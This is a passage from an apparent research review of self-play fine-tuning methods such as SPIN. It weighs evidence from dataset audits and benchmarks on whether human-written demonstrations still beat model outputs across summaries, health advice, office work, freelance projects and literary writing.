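$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y)) + \log \sigma(-\hat r(x,y'))\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}$$

If $y$ and $y'$ are identical, this loss is lowest when $\hat r = 0$, meaning the probability of that response is unchanged. An identical pair therefore keeps the model from drifting. Wang, Chen and colleagues report steady improvement with this loss, including a rise from 37.7 to 46.0 on GSM8K for Mistral-7B.

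They also prove that the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the dataset's distribution, so the dataset still limits the model's quality. If a model starts out better than the dataset, a more stable method would more reliably lower it to the dataset's level.

#### Wrongly ordered pairs

In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that for some prompts the dataset's answer may be no better than the model's, or partly worse. They argue that such pairs give the model a misleading reward, and that nothing in SPIN limits how large that reward can grow.

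In SPIN, the ideal reward for a response is the logarithm of how much more often the dataset contains it than the model writes it. For an answer that the model writes a thousand times as often, this is −6.9, and for one it writes a million times as often, −13.8. Li, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on large rewards, with strength $c$, which changes the ideal reward to

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{c} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) - \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) + \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}$$

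This reward never goes below $-1/c$, so both answers receive almost the same penalty. The limit should reduce the harm from a wrongly ordered pair, but a good answer that rarely appears in the dataset still receives a negative reward.

Wrong labels are a plausible cause of trouble in Xie's experiment, where a program and a judge found many of them. They explain the decline on UltraChat less well. ChatGPT's answers in that dataset were probably better than a seven-billion-parameter model's, and models trained with T-SPIN and SPACE kept improving while learning to prefer the same dataset's answers to their own. If most of those labels had been wrong, these models should have declined too.

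#### A mismatch between reward and probability

SPIN rewards a response for becoming more probable than it was in the previous round, even if it is still improbable. In the unemployment example, DPO's loss fell although the contractor's answer remained 50 times less probable than the model's. Wang and colleagues found that in the second round of SPIN, nearly half of the dataset's answers had a higher implicit reward than the model's sample but a lower probability.

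That count doesn't prove harm by itself, because a model usually gives its own samples a higher probability than text from elsewhere, and the probability of a whole response also depends on its length. The run without a reference policy is better evidence. It did not decline after the second round. But it is a single run on one model, and removing the reference policy changes the size and direction of the updates as well as the match between reward and probability.

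When the demonstrations are worse than the model's answers, this mismatch partly protects the model. A loss without a reference policy keeps pushing the model strongly toward the dataset's answer until that answer is more probable than the model's own. T-SPIN could therefore do more damage than SPIN when trained on poor human text, but Wang and colleagues did not test that case.

#### Reused prompts and drift

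In Chen and colleagues' setup, the model sees each of the 50,000 dataset answers 14 times over four rounds, after already seeing it during SFT. The model can lower its loss on these pairs by memorizing which responses were chosen, without learning anything useful for new prompts. Performance fell from 58.14 to 57.23 after one more pass of SFT, which shows that repetition can hurt in this setting. However, performance levelled off without falling during longer training within SPIN's first round, and T-SPIN kept improving over five rounds while reusing its 50,000 examples.

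A related cause may be that the model drifts away from what it learned in pretraining as it learns to write like the dataset. This could explain why instruction-following scores rise while knowledge scores fall, which none of the other explanations clearly predicts. It would also fit the benefit that Alami and colleagues saw from a penalty tied to the starting model.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

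None of these studies used answers that people wrote for the prompts. An experiment that varied the suspected causes one at a time on such answers would need a model that can beat some but not all of them, and a measure of quality that doesn't depend on resembling them. Programming problems with human solutions would suit this experiment, because hidden tests can score both the human's program and the model's.

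The baseline would be ordinary SPIN, run with the same learning rate and $\lambda$ in every round until its performance clearly declines. Each other run would change one thing.

| Change to ordinary SPIN | Cause it would point to if the decline disappears |
|---|---|
| Swap the labels wherever the model's program passes more tests | Wrongly ordered pairs |
| Use SPACE's loss, which stays informative for identical pairs | Vanishing signal |
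| Remove the reference policy | Mismatch between reward and probability |
| Use new prompts and demonstrations in every round | Overfitting |
| Add a KL penalty towards the starting model | Drift |

The first change should keep tied pairs as they are, since dropping them would also alter the strength of the signal. Every run should have the same number of updates. Each should also be repeated with several random seeds, because the declines reported so far are often smaller than two points. Some changes may work only in combination, so the most promising ones should also be tested together.

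Researchers could run an easier test with ordinary SPIN. Before training, they would sort the types of problem by how often the human solution is better than the model's, and set aside some problems of each type for measurement. If wrongly ordered pairs cause the decline, performance should fall earliest and most on the types where the human solutions are usually worse, and might keep rising on the others. Overfitting or a faulty loss should lower performance similarly on both groups.

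## What audits of human-written instruction datasets have found

Audits suggest that in 2023 or 2024 ChatGPT wrote better answers than most ordinary contributors to a well-known human-written dataset. Human writing chosen for its quality has fared better against models, and in a 2026 audit human texts beat three models about nine times out of ten. Much of the measured gap between human and model answers comes from wording and length rather than mistakes.

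### Llama 2

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2* how Meta trained its chat models. Meta found that many public datasets lacked variety and quality, so it set aside millions of their examples and paid vendors for new demonstrations. Training on the smaller, better dataset improved the results. But data from different vendors led to markedly different models, so the researchers examined 180 examples by hand, comparing each human answer with a sample from the fine-tuned model. They were surprised to find that the samples were "often competitive" with the human answers. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and moved its effort to comparisons between model answers, eventually collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons.

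The paper doesn't report a count of wins. "Competitive" is roughly what we would expect from the ceiling argument. If the model's samples and the human answers were evenly matched, half of the pairs that rank the human answer above the model's would be in the wrong order.

Touvron and colleagues go further in their discussion, saying that even proficient annotators vary a lot, so a model trained on their demonstrations also learns from the worst ones. They add that the skill of the best annotators caps the model's performance. (The ceiling argument sets a stricter limit, the annotators' average.) They argue that people can still judge answers they couldn't have written, so reinforcement learning from comparisons can take a model past its annotators. They conclude that supervised data "may no longer be the gold standard". As evidence that models surpass annotators, they cite other researchers'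 work rather than a test against their own annotators.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic compared human-written replies with replies from its own models. Hired writers composed "fairly ideal" conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers removed the assistant's last reply from each conversation and generated 17 replacements with their best models. They kept the one their reward model ranked in the middle, so that a writer's only attempt wasn't compared with the best of 17. Crowdworkers slightly preferred the models' replies. The reward model also scored them higher, but the researchers warn that this may largely reflect overfitting, since the models had been trained to score well on that same reward model. An auditor should therefore use a judge that played no part in training.

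### Four ways to audit a dataset

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting errors | Checks a random sample of answers against a list of faults | A faultless answer can still be worse than the model's |
| Rating | Gives each answer a score | The score depends on the rater's standards, and a fluent mistake can score well |
| Blind comparison | Shows a judge a human answer and a model's answer without revealing which is which | The reason for the choice, which may be length or polish |
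| Retraining | Trains one model on the original data and another on cleaned or replaced data | Whether the new data has better content or is just easier to learn from |

Only a blind comparison of the human demonstrations with answers from the model in training directly estimates the share of wrongly ordered pairs, those in which the model's answer is better than the demonstration. Unlike a count of errors in the demonstrations, this estimate goes out of date as the model improves.

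Small samples limit all four methods. If a share $p$ of $n$ sampled answers fails, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 180 examples and a share near one half, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that a label is unreliable overall, but not to identify the types of prompt on which it still works.

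Model-written data can also fail an audit. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) used a language model to rebuild poor training examples from their source texts, then checked 30 of the 54,888 results by hand. Over 90% of the questions were clear, but only 60% of the answers were faithful and consistent, and 14 of the 30 examples passed all five checks. With so few examples, the true pass rate could be from about 30% to 64%.

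Larger audits take a long time when the examples are complex. *QUEST* (2026) audited 200 model-written tasks for training research agents, and more than 95% passed on each criterion. A single task could have over 100 scoring criteria and 2,000 lines of checking code, and take more than an hour to inspect. At one hour per task, the audit would take one person five working weeks.

### Separating mistakes from matters of taste

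An audit is more useful if it records why an answer falls short. The rating form for *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of scored model answers, is a good template. Raters score correctness and completeness separately from clarity, and tick boxes for faults such as incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information, repetition and contradictions.

On this form, the InstructGPT contractor's summary would get a tick for incorrect information but not for missing information. Another answer of the same length might leave out something the user needs.

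These faults have different consequences when a developer labels the human answer as better. Almost any user would want the opposite label if the answer contains a factual error, but some would agree with the label if the answer is plain or brief, and the model may learn a style that suits them.

Omissions may be especially common in tedious work. In *Zero-shot Slot Filling in the Age of LLMs for Dialogue Systems* (2024), people and language models labeled details in conversation transcripts. In a check of 20 transcripts, the people had missed about twice as many labels as the models. A model trained only on human labels scored 0.74 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong labels, compared with 0.77 for one trained only on model labels. Writing answers is a different task, but tired writers may also leave things out.

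### Dolly

More than 5,000 contributors at the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, a set of about 15,000 prompts and answers. *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) compared these answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders. It preferred ChatGPT's answer in 9,914 pairs and the human answer in 1,997, and a little over 3,000 were ties.

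If a developer had trained ChatGPT to prefer Dolly's answers to its own, about two-thirds of the labels would have been wrong by GPT-4's judgment. Excluding ties, the share is 83%, which gives a signal of −0.66 under the $1-2p$ rule, so training would have pushed the model toward worse answers. The true share could be lower, because GPT-4 may favor text from a related model, and the counts don't distinguish answers that lost for factual errors from those that lost for being short or plain. A model much weaker than ChatGPT would also have lost more of these comparisons to Dolly's answers.

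*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each Dolly answer from 0 to 5. Only 2,996 answers, or 20%, scored at least 4.5. At the same threshold, only 18% of answers passed in Alpaca, a dataset written by an older OpenAI model, so a low pass rate on this test is not a sign that people write worse than models.

Chen, Li and colleagues then trained models on the 2,996 answers that passed and on the full dataset. GPT-4 preferred the models trained on the smaller set. The larger of their two models, with 13 billion parameters, did better on all four benchmarks when trained on the smaller set than when trained on the full dataset or on 3,000 random Dolly examples. The comparison with the random examples rules out the possibility that using less data was enough to help.

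But filtering changes the mix of prompts as well as the quality of the answers. If ChatGPT gave its highest ratings to simple factual questions, the filtered set would contain a larger share of them. A fairer test keeps the prompts and replaces only the answers.

### Volunteers and professional annotators

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Over 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of conversations with an imagined assistant. They also flagged spam, scored messages for quality and ranked competing replies to the same message. Volunteers earned points for contributing, and a "Trollboard" helped moderators find those whose contributions drew the most complaints.

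A developer can use the rankings to keep only the best human reply to each message, which should remove many of the worst demonstrations. But the rankings only compare human replies with each other, so even the top reply may be worse than a model's. A small number of users wrote a large share of the messages, so a random sample would mostly test those few writers. An auditor should therefore also report results by contributor.

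Quality also depends on what people are trying to do. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) studied messages that the public sent to the chatbot BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers rated 7,172 of them and judged 66.3% good. The figure was 74.7% in ordinary conversations and 46.6% in hostile ones. Nobody wrote these messages as demonstrations, so the rates don't carry over to datasets like Dolly, but they show that quality can vary widely within a dataset.

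Professional staff work under closer supervision. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a Polish dataset with about 47,000 human-written examples. The team employed more than 50 graduates, trained new annotators for four weeks and had a senior annotator with a doctorate review every example. They didn't measure how often annotators agreed, arguing that tasks such as writing an email have no single right answer. That is reasonable, but it means there is no published error rate. Two reviewers could still have checked the same sample of finished answers for mistakes.

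The project's annotators began by adapting about 6,500 examples from three existing English datasets, including ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with written explanations. Many of the examples were poor, simplistic or wrong. They became useful after corrections, which suggests that people can often repair a weak demonstration instead of discarding it.

Careful selection can also make up for a dataset's small size. LIMA has only about 1,000 examples, which Pęzik and colleagues describe as hand-written and curated from question-and-answer forums. Touvron and colleagues compare its results with their own finding that a limited amount of clean data can be enough.

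### Model-written text in human datasets

A dataset labeled as human-written may contain text from language models. Earlier studies of self-play treated UltraChat as human-written, although ChatGPT wrote all of it. Model-written text is harder to spot when it makes up only part of a dataset.

OpenAssistant includes 8,576 messages that its makers identify as synthetic, about 5% of the total. Kilcher and colleagues say some users may also have automated their entries, despite efforts to prevent copying. The project's points and leaderboards may have encouraged this, since a pasted answer takes little work and could rank well.

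Professional annotators may use models openly. PLLuM's guidelines allowed programming annotators to use a model's answers as a reference if they checked them thoroughly. For some conversations, annotators corrected replies from early versions of the project's own models. The project still counts such examples as "organic", its word for human-written. Pęzik and colleagues note that people who write demonstrations now have to learn the style of chatbot answers, so even text a person typed from scratch may be influenced by a model.

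Undetected model-written answers in a human dataset can make human writers look better than they are. Suppose people wrote 80% of the answers, and these beat the model's answers 20% of the time. The other 20% were pasted from an equally good model and win half the time. An auditor who didn't know about the pasted answers would measure a human win rate of 26%.

### Replacing human answers with model answers

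Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, replaced the human answers in five datasets with answers from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then trained two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B, on each set of answers. GSM8K and MATH contain math problems, ECQA tests common sense, and HumanEval and MBPP ask for short programs. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly after training on the same kind of task.

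| Task | Mistral, human answers | Mistral, GPT-4 answers | Mistral, Claude answers | Llama, human answers | Llama, GPT-4 answers | Llama, Claude answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| MATH (algebra) | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| ECQA | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| HumanEval | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
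| MBPP | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |

The GPT-4 answers gave a higher score than the human answers in all ten comparisons, and the Claude answers did so in nine. Some differences are too small to mean much, especially on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. Mistral's differences in math are much larger than chance would explain.

Training on human answers could also damage skills that the training didn't cover. Mistral solved 41.3% of the GSM8K problems before training, 26.4% after training on human algebra solutions, and 55.3% after training on GPT-4's solutions to the same algebra problems. Training on ECQA's human explanations lowered its GSM8K score to 25.8%, while training on GPT-4's explanations raised it to 46.2%. Llama's GSM8K score also fell after training on the human ECQA explanations, from 35.0% to 13.2%, but stayed about the same after training on the human algebra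 solutions.

The human math solutions were less useful for training than GPT-4's, but factual errors are unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers scored models against the datasets' own final answers, so a human solution almost always ends with the answer that counts as correct. GPT-4 saw only the math questions and probably got some of them wrong. For ECQA, it also saw the correct choice, so its explanations there had human help.

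A small model may learn less from a short, correct solution than from a longer one, even if the short one is just as good for a reader who knows algebra. Retraining can therefore show that human answers are poor training material without showing that a judge would, or should, rank them lower in a preference pair.

### How much of the gap is wording

Ren and colleagues think that much of the gap comes from how familiar the text is to the model. They measure this with perplexity, which is low when the model gives each token of a text a high probability:

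$$\text{perplexity}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Answers from all the language models tested had much lower perplexity than the human answers.

One experiment tested whether wording alone matters by having GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and sorting the versions by perplexity, a measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a model. Mistral scored 30.3% in algebra after training on the more familiar versions and 23.1% after training on the less familiar ones. The scores were 60.0% and 54.7% on GSM8K, and 72.2% and 70.2% on ECQA. The paraphrases were meant to keep the meaning, so most of these differences should come from wording. The algebra difference is about three-quarters of the gap between training on human answers and training on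 GPT-4 answers.

In another experiment, Mistral rewrote the human answers in its own style, and the researchers kept only the rewrites that still reached the right answer.

| Task | Original human answers | Human answers in Mistral's style | GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.4 | 51.0 | 59.7 |
| ECQA | 68.0 | 69.0 | 72.2 |

Rewriting closed nearly half of the gap on GSM8K and about a quarter of the gap on ECQA, although only 74% of the GSM8K examples passed the check. In algebra, only 24% of the rewritten solutions were correct. On the roughly 240 problems that remained, the rewritten solutions gave a score of 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for the human ones. These are rough estimates of the effect of style, because Mistral may also have added steps that the human writer left out.

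The human algebra solutions may have been worse training data partly because they were shorter, averaging 162 tokens compared with about 327 for GPT-4's. But making human answers longer would not necessarily improve them as training data. When GPT-4 wrote more detailed solutions, averaging 452 tokens, Mistral's score fell from 30.2% to 23.9%.

A model trained on pairs that rank a person's answer above a model's also learns the person's wording, and the experiments with Mistral suggest that this can make the model worse at the task even when the content of the person's answer is good.

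### Where human text still wins

Human explanations were less useful for training than GPT-4's, but in one comparison especially relevant to self-play, they were more useful than the model's own answers. Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on its own answers to ECQA questions, keeping only those that reached the right choice. It scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% when trained on the human explanations. Many of its own answers had reached the right choice through poor reasoning.

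Skilled human writing has an even larger advantage over model output in *HoWToBench* (2026), a test of writing ability. Experts read each of 1,302 human texts alongside texts by GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and picked the best of the four. They picked the human text in all but 137 cases (10.5%). Two experts judged each case independently and agreed 96.7% of the time.

Two features of the test favored the human writers. A model had written the instructions to match existing human texts, so those texts were bound to fit. The competing models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, if all four texts had been equally good, the experts would have chosen a model's text about 75% of the time. The researchers replaced the 137 human texts that lost with the experts' choices, so the benchmark's references are still mostly human-written but now include some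 by models.

The Polish project found weaknesses in model text that an English-speaking auditor would miss. GPT-4 opened a formal Polish email with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which sounds unnatural in Polish, and it followed English punctuation habits. Pęzik and colleagues report that early versions of their own models switched between Polish and English conventions, but that fewer than 100 well-written emails were enough to teach the models the Polish ones.

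The project's benchmark results are less favorable to human demonstrations. On 600 questions about Polish language and culture, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 38.7% after training on the project's examples, compared with 47.8% for Meta's own chat version. It reached 65.2% only when the project first pretrained it further on Polish text. The demonstrations could teach the model how to write a Polish email, but most of its knowledge of Poland had to come from other sources.

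People also remain a good source of prompts. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) paired questions that real users had asked chatbots with answers from newer models. It compared the result with Magpie, a dataset of model-written questions and answers. When the same model wrote the answers and both datasets had 200,000 examples, a Llama model trained on the human questions scored 6.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench, and one trained on Magpie scored 5.82. With a different answering model and about 49,000 examples, the scores were 6.20 and 5.61.

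A developer can discard the human-written answers in a dataset and still benefit from the questions. For example, Dolly's human-written answers may have lost most of their comparisons with ChatGPT's, but its prompts still show what people wanted to ask.

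## How model outputs compare with the work of experts

On many written tasks, experts now prefer a model's answer to another expert's, but people still clearly do better at some kinds of work. In blind comparisons of office work, professionals judged the best model's output to be at least as good as a colleague's in about three-quarters of tasks. In a test on freelance projects such as 3D design and video, the best model's output met that standard in about one project in six.

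### Summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries by the posts' writers. Labelers hired and trained for the project preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the writers' summaries, 43% of the time, which fits the argument that imitation limits a model to the quality of its demonstrations. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, the figure was about 65% after an adjustment for its longer summaries.

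The 65% win rate understates how often the model's summary was better, because judges' mistakes pull win rates towards 50%. Labelers agreed with each other on 73% of these comparisons, as they would if each picked the better summary about 84% of the time. On that assumption, the model's summary was better than the poster's for about 72% of the posts.

For news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, labelers preferred even an article's first three sentences to the dataset's human-written reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which the reference had lost badly. Thirteen of those references left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The references came from the highlights on the news sites, which were often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The journalists may have done their job well, since they weren't trying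 to write summaries that stand alone.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) replaced such references with better human work. They used a test to select six freelance writers and paid them $4 for each summary of about 50 words, which took 12 to 15 minutes to write. Crowdworkers then rated 100 of these summaries, summaries by a version of InstructGPT, and the datasets' references on the same scales.

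| Source of summary | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| InstructGPT | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Datasets' references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |

The model's summaries were far better than one set of human summaries and about as good as the other. Results from the same period also vary with the human text used. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), InstructGPT's summaries won 35% of comparisons with human summaries, and those from the paper's best method won 51%.

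Zhang and colleagues also asked six judges to compare 100 pairs of summaries, each with one by a freelancer and one by the model. Overall, the judges liked the freelancers' and the model's summaries equally. But they agreed with one another little more than by chance, because each judge consistently preferred one style or the other. So for many of these pairs, which summary should be labeled as better depends on the reader.

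One of the judges had also written summaries for the study. Like the other writers, this judge mostly paraphrased, while the model copied long stretches from the article. Yet the judge preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. The judge could have copied sentences too, so this result weakens the argument that people demonstrate the answer they think is best among those they could give.

Poor human examples in a prompt can also make a model's output worse, even if the model isn't trained on them. Only 37% of the reference summaries in XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, were faithful to the article. When Zhang and colleagues put five of these summaries in the prompt as examples, the share of faithful summaries from InstructGPT fell from 97% to 77%.

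### WebGPT and the number of attempts

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared a model's answers with those of the people who had demonstrated its task. Contractors used a text-based web browser to research questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and wrote answers with references. The researchers trained a version of GPT-3 on about 6,000 of these demonstrations. Labelers preferred the final system's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

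The system did even better against the forum's highest-voted answers, with judges preferring its answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful, because the demonstrators worked to nearly the same criteria as the judges and gave references that the judges could check. Many of the forum's questions had received only a few answers, written with little effort.

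But even the first comparison favored the system, which wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that a reward model ranked highest, while the demonstrator wrote only one. Anthropic had avoided this problem in its own test by using the middle-ranked of 17 replies. A human-over-model pair normally contains a single model sample, not the best of 64, so the 56% figure doesn't show how often such a pair would be wrongly ordered.

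Two other results allow an estimate. Labelers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the model after SFT 68% of the time, and they preferred the model after reinforcement learning to the one after SFT 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the SFT model's chance of beating a demonstrator is

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{0.56}{0.44} - \log\frac{0.68}{0.32}\right) \approx 0.37$$

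| Model's answer | Win rate against the demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Best of 64 after SFT | 56% (measured) |
| Single answer after reinforcement learning | About 45% (estimated) |
| Single answer after SFT | About 37% (estimated) |

If these estimates are right, labeling the demonstrator's answer as better would have been correct for most single samples, even though the full system beat the demonstrators.

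People also produce better work when they can choose the best of several attempts. Suppose a writer's drafts and a model's answers vary equally in quality, with a standard deviation of one point, and the writer's average is half a point lower. One draft by the writer beats one answer by the model about 36% of the time. If the writer produces three drafts and can tell which is best, that draft beats one answer by the model about 61% of the time. So a comparison that gives experts time for only one draft may be a poor guide to how the model compares with demonstrations that took several.

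WebGPT's advantage didn't extend to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. 75% of its answers were true, which was still below human performance.

### Health questions

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 realistic medical conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped write the conversations and the scoring criteria. GPT-4.1 applies the criteria, and it agreed with physicians about as much as they agreed with one another.

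OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the questions, either from scratch or by editing model answers. With models from September 2024, the physicians' edits improved the answers, while the answers they wrote from scratch scored lowest. A developer training one of those models would therefore usually have done well to use an edited answer as the chosen response, rather than one a physician wrote from scratch.

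By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians' answers. The score of OpenAI's models had nearly doubled in under a year, from 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 0.60 for o3. But OpenAI acknowledges that physicians don't usually write chat replies to patients, so the test measures their performance at an unfamiliar kind of writing rather than their clinical skill.

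OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison under conditions more favorable to the physicians, who had unlimited time and could use the internet, but not AI. A separate panel of physicians judged 3,500 responses by physicians and by several generations of models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians. It scored higher in all five categories, with a top score of 89.9%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*.

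The panel also found that GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely than physicians to miss warning signs or fail to ask for necessary details. These faults matter to patients, so the model's advantage wasn't only in how well its answers were written. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and a higher average rating doesn't show how often a physician's answer was better.

A developer training a model this strong shouldn't presume that physicians write better ordinary health advice than the model does, though they may still write better advice than a weaker model.

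### Office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years' experience. The tasks come from the professionals' own work and require products such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to the research group Epoch AI, the full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, and experts in the field judge the products. An expert sees the task and two unlabeled products, one by a model and one by a professional, and either ranks one higher or calls a tie.

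The first results, from September 2025, covered 220 tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47% of its comparisons and GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts*. In later results, the top model won or tied about 74%.

These figures count ties in the model's favor, so the professional's work was strictly better than the best model's in 53% of the tasks in September 2025 and in about 26% in the later results. Always preferring the professional's version would therefore have given a correct label in the same percentages of tasks.

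Results also varied by file format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 won 45% to 50% of comparisons involving PDFs, spreadsheets, presentations and other files. Both Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 did worse on plain text. The article suggests that neat layout may have swayed the judges. Most preference pairs for language models contain plain text, so the overall GDPval figure may overstate how many of those pairs would be wrongly ordered.

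More recent rankings don't show how much models have improved since. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a late-2026 ranking of models on these tasks, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866 and Muse Wonder Full second with 1857. A nine-point lead means an expected win rate of about 51%, so the top two models are close to each other, but the ratings don't show how often either would beat a professional.

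In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that GDPval's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could do the whole job. This limit is important for predictions about employment but matters less for preference pairs, because most prompts in training datasets are also self-contained.

### Freelance projects

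*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found a very different result when it tested AI agents, models that can operate software, on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations, audio and web apps. The 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, which created the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety.

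Human evaluators compare each agent's work with the freelancer's. The main score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to July 2026.

| Agent | At least as good as the freelancer's work | Freelancer's work better |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release, October 2025 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
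| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 84.2% |

Even against Fable 5, always labeling the freelancer's work as better would be correct 84% of the time. Under the $1-2p$ rule, the signal is then at least 0.68, and higher if some of the other 16% were ties. The signal is probably weaker now because newer models have come out.

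The agents scored low even though each of the three newest had up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticized the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The larger amount is not far below what the median client paid a person.

One project asked for a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety judged that a client wouldn't accept it as finished work. A jeweler who had to make the ring would notice this flaw immediately, though it is easy to miss in a small image.

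How long a project takes a person is a poor predictor of whether the person or the model will do it better. Agents succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. They still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but in minutes they can finish coding or digital art that would take a person hours. Developers who want to keep training pairs that favor the human's answer only where people do better would therefore need to sort tasks by the skills involved rather than by how hard they are for people.

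### Literary writing

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) tests ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini against writers trained in master of fine arts (MFA) programs. The writers and models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Nobel laureates. Twenty-eight readers with MFA training and a group of college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

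General readers and MFA-trained readers both preferred the AI text once the model had been fine-tuned on the author's books. General readers preferred it by a wider margin, for both writing quality and closeness to the author's style. The measured share of wrongly ordered pairs would therefore depend on which readers a developer hired.

Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs that a model had written the text. AI detectors flagged 97% of the passages from models that had received only instructions and examples in the prompt, compared with 3% of those from the fine-tuned model. The results are evidence that human writing is valuable training data, because after training on books by excellent authors, the model wrote passages that readers preferred to those of trained writers.

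The writers who lost were imitating the styles of famous authors, who weren't competing themselves. Passages of 450 words are also too short to show whether a model can sustain a plot or develop a character over a whole book.

In HoWToBench, by contrast, experts picked the human text over texts from three models about nine times out of ten. Those models weren't fine-tuned on a particular author, and the human texts were finished pieces that people had written for their own purposes. A well-chosen published text can be a much stronger demonstration than one written on request.

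### Where a human answer is still probably better

The evidence supports presuming that a person's answer is better than a model's mainly for two kinds of work. One is professional work that requires specialized software and close inspection of the result, such as 3D design. The other is writing that someone has selected for its quality, at least when the model hasn't been trained on similar text. For summaries, written health advice and routine office documents, knowing that a professional wrote an answer is no longer enough to justify labeling it as better when the model is among the strongest available.

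Languages with little written text are a likely third case, though the evidence is weaker. HealthBench covers 49 languages, but a good overall score could hide poor results in the smaller ones. Suppose a model wins 80% of comparisons in languages that make up 95% of a test, and only 20% in the remaining languages. Its overall win rate is still 77%. A developer who relied on that figure for one of the remaining languages would reverse the labels that favor human demonstrations, even though those labels are right four times out of five.

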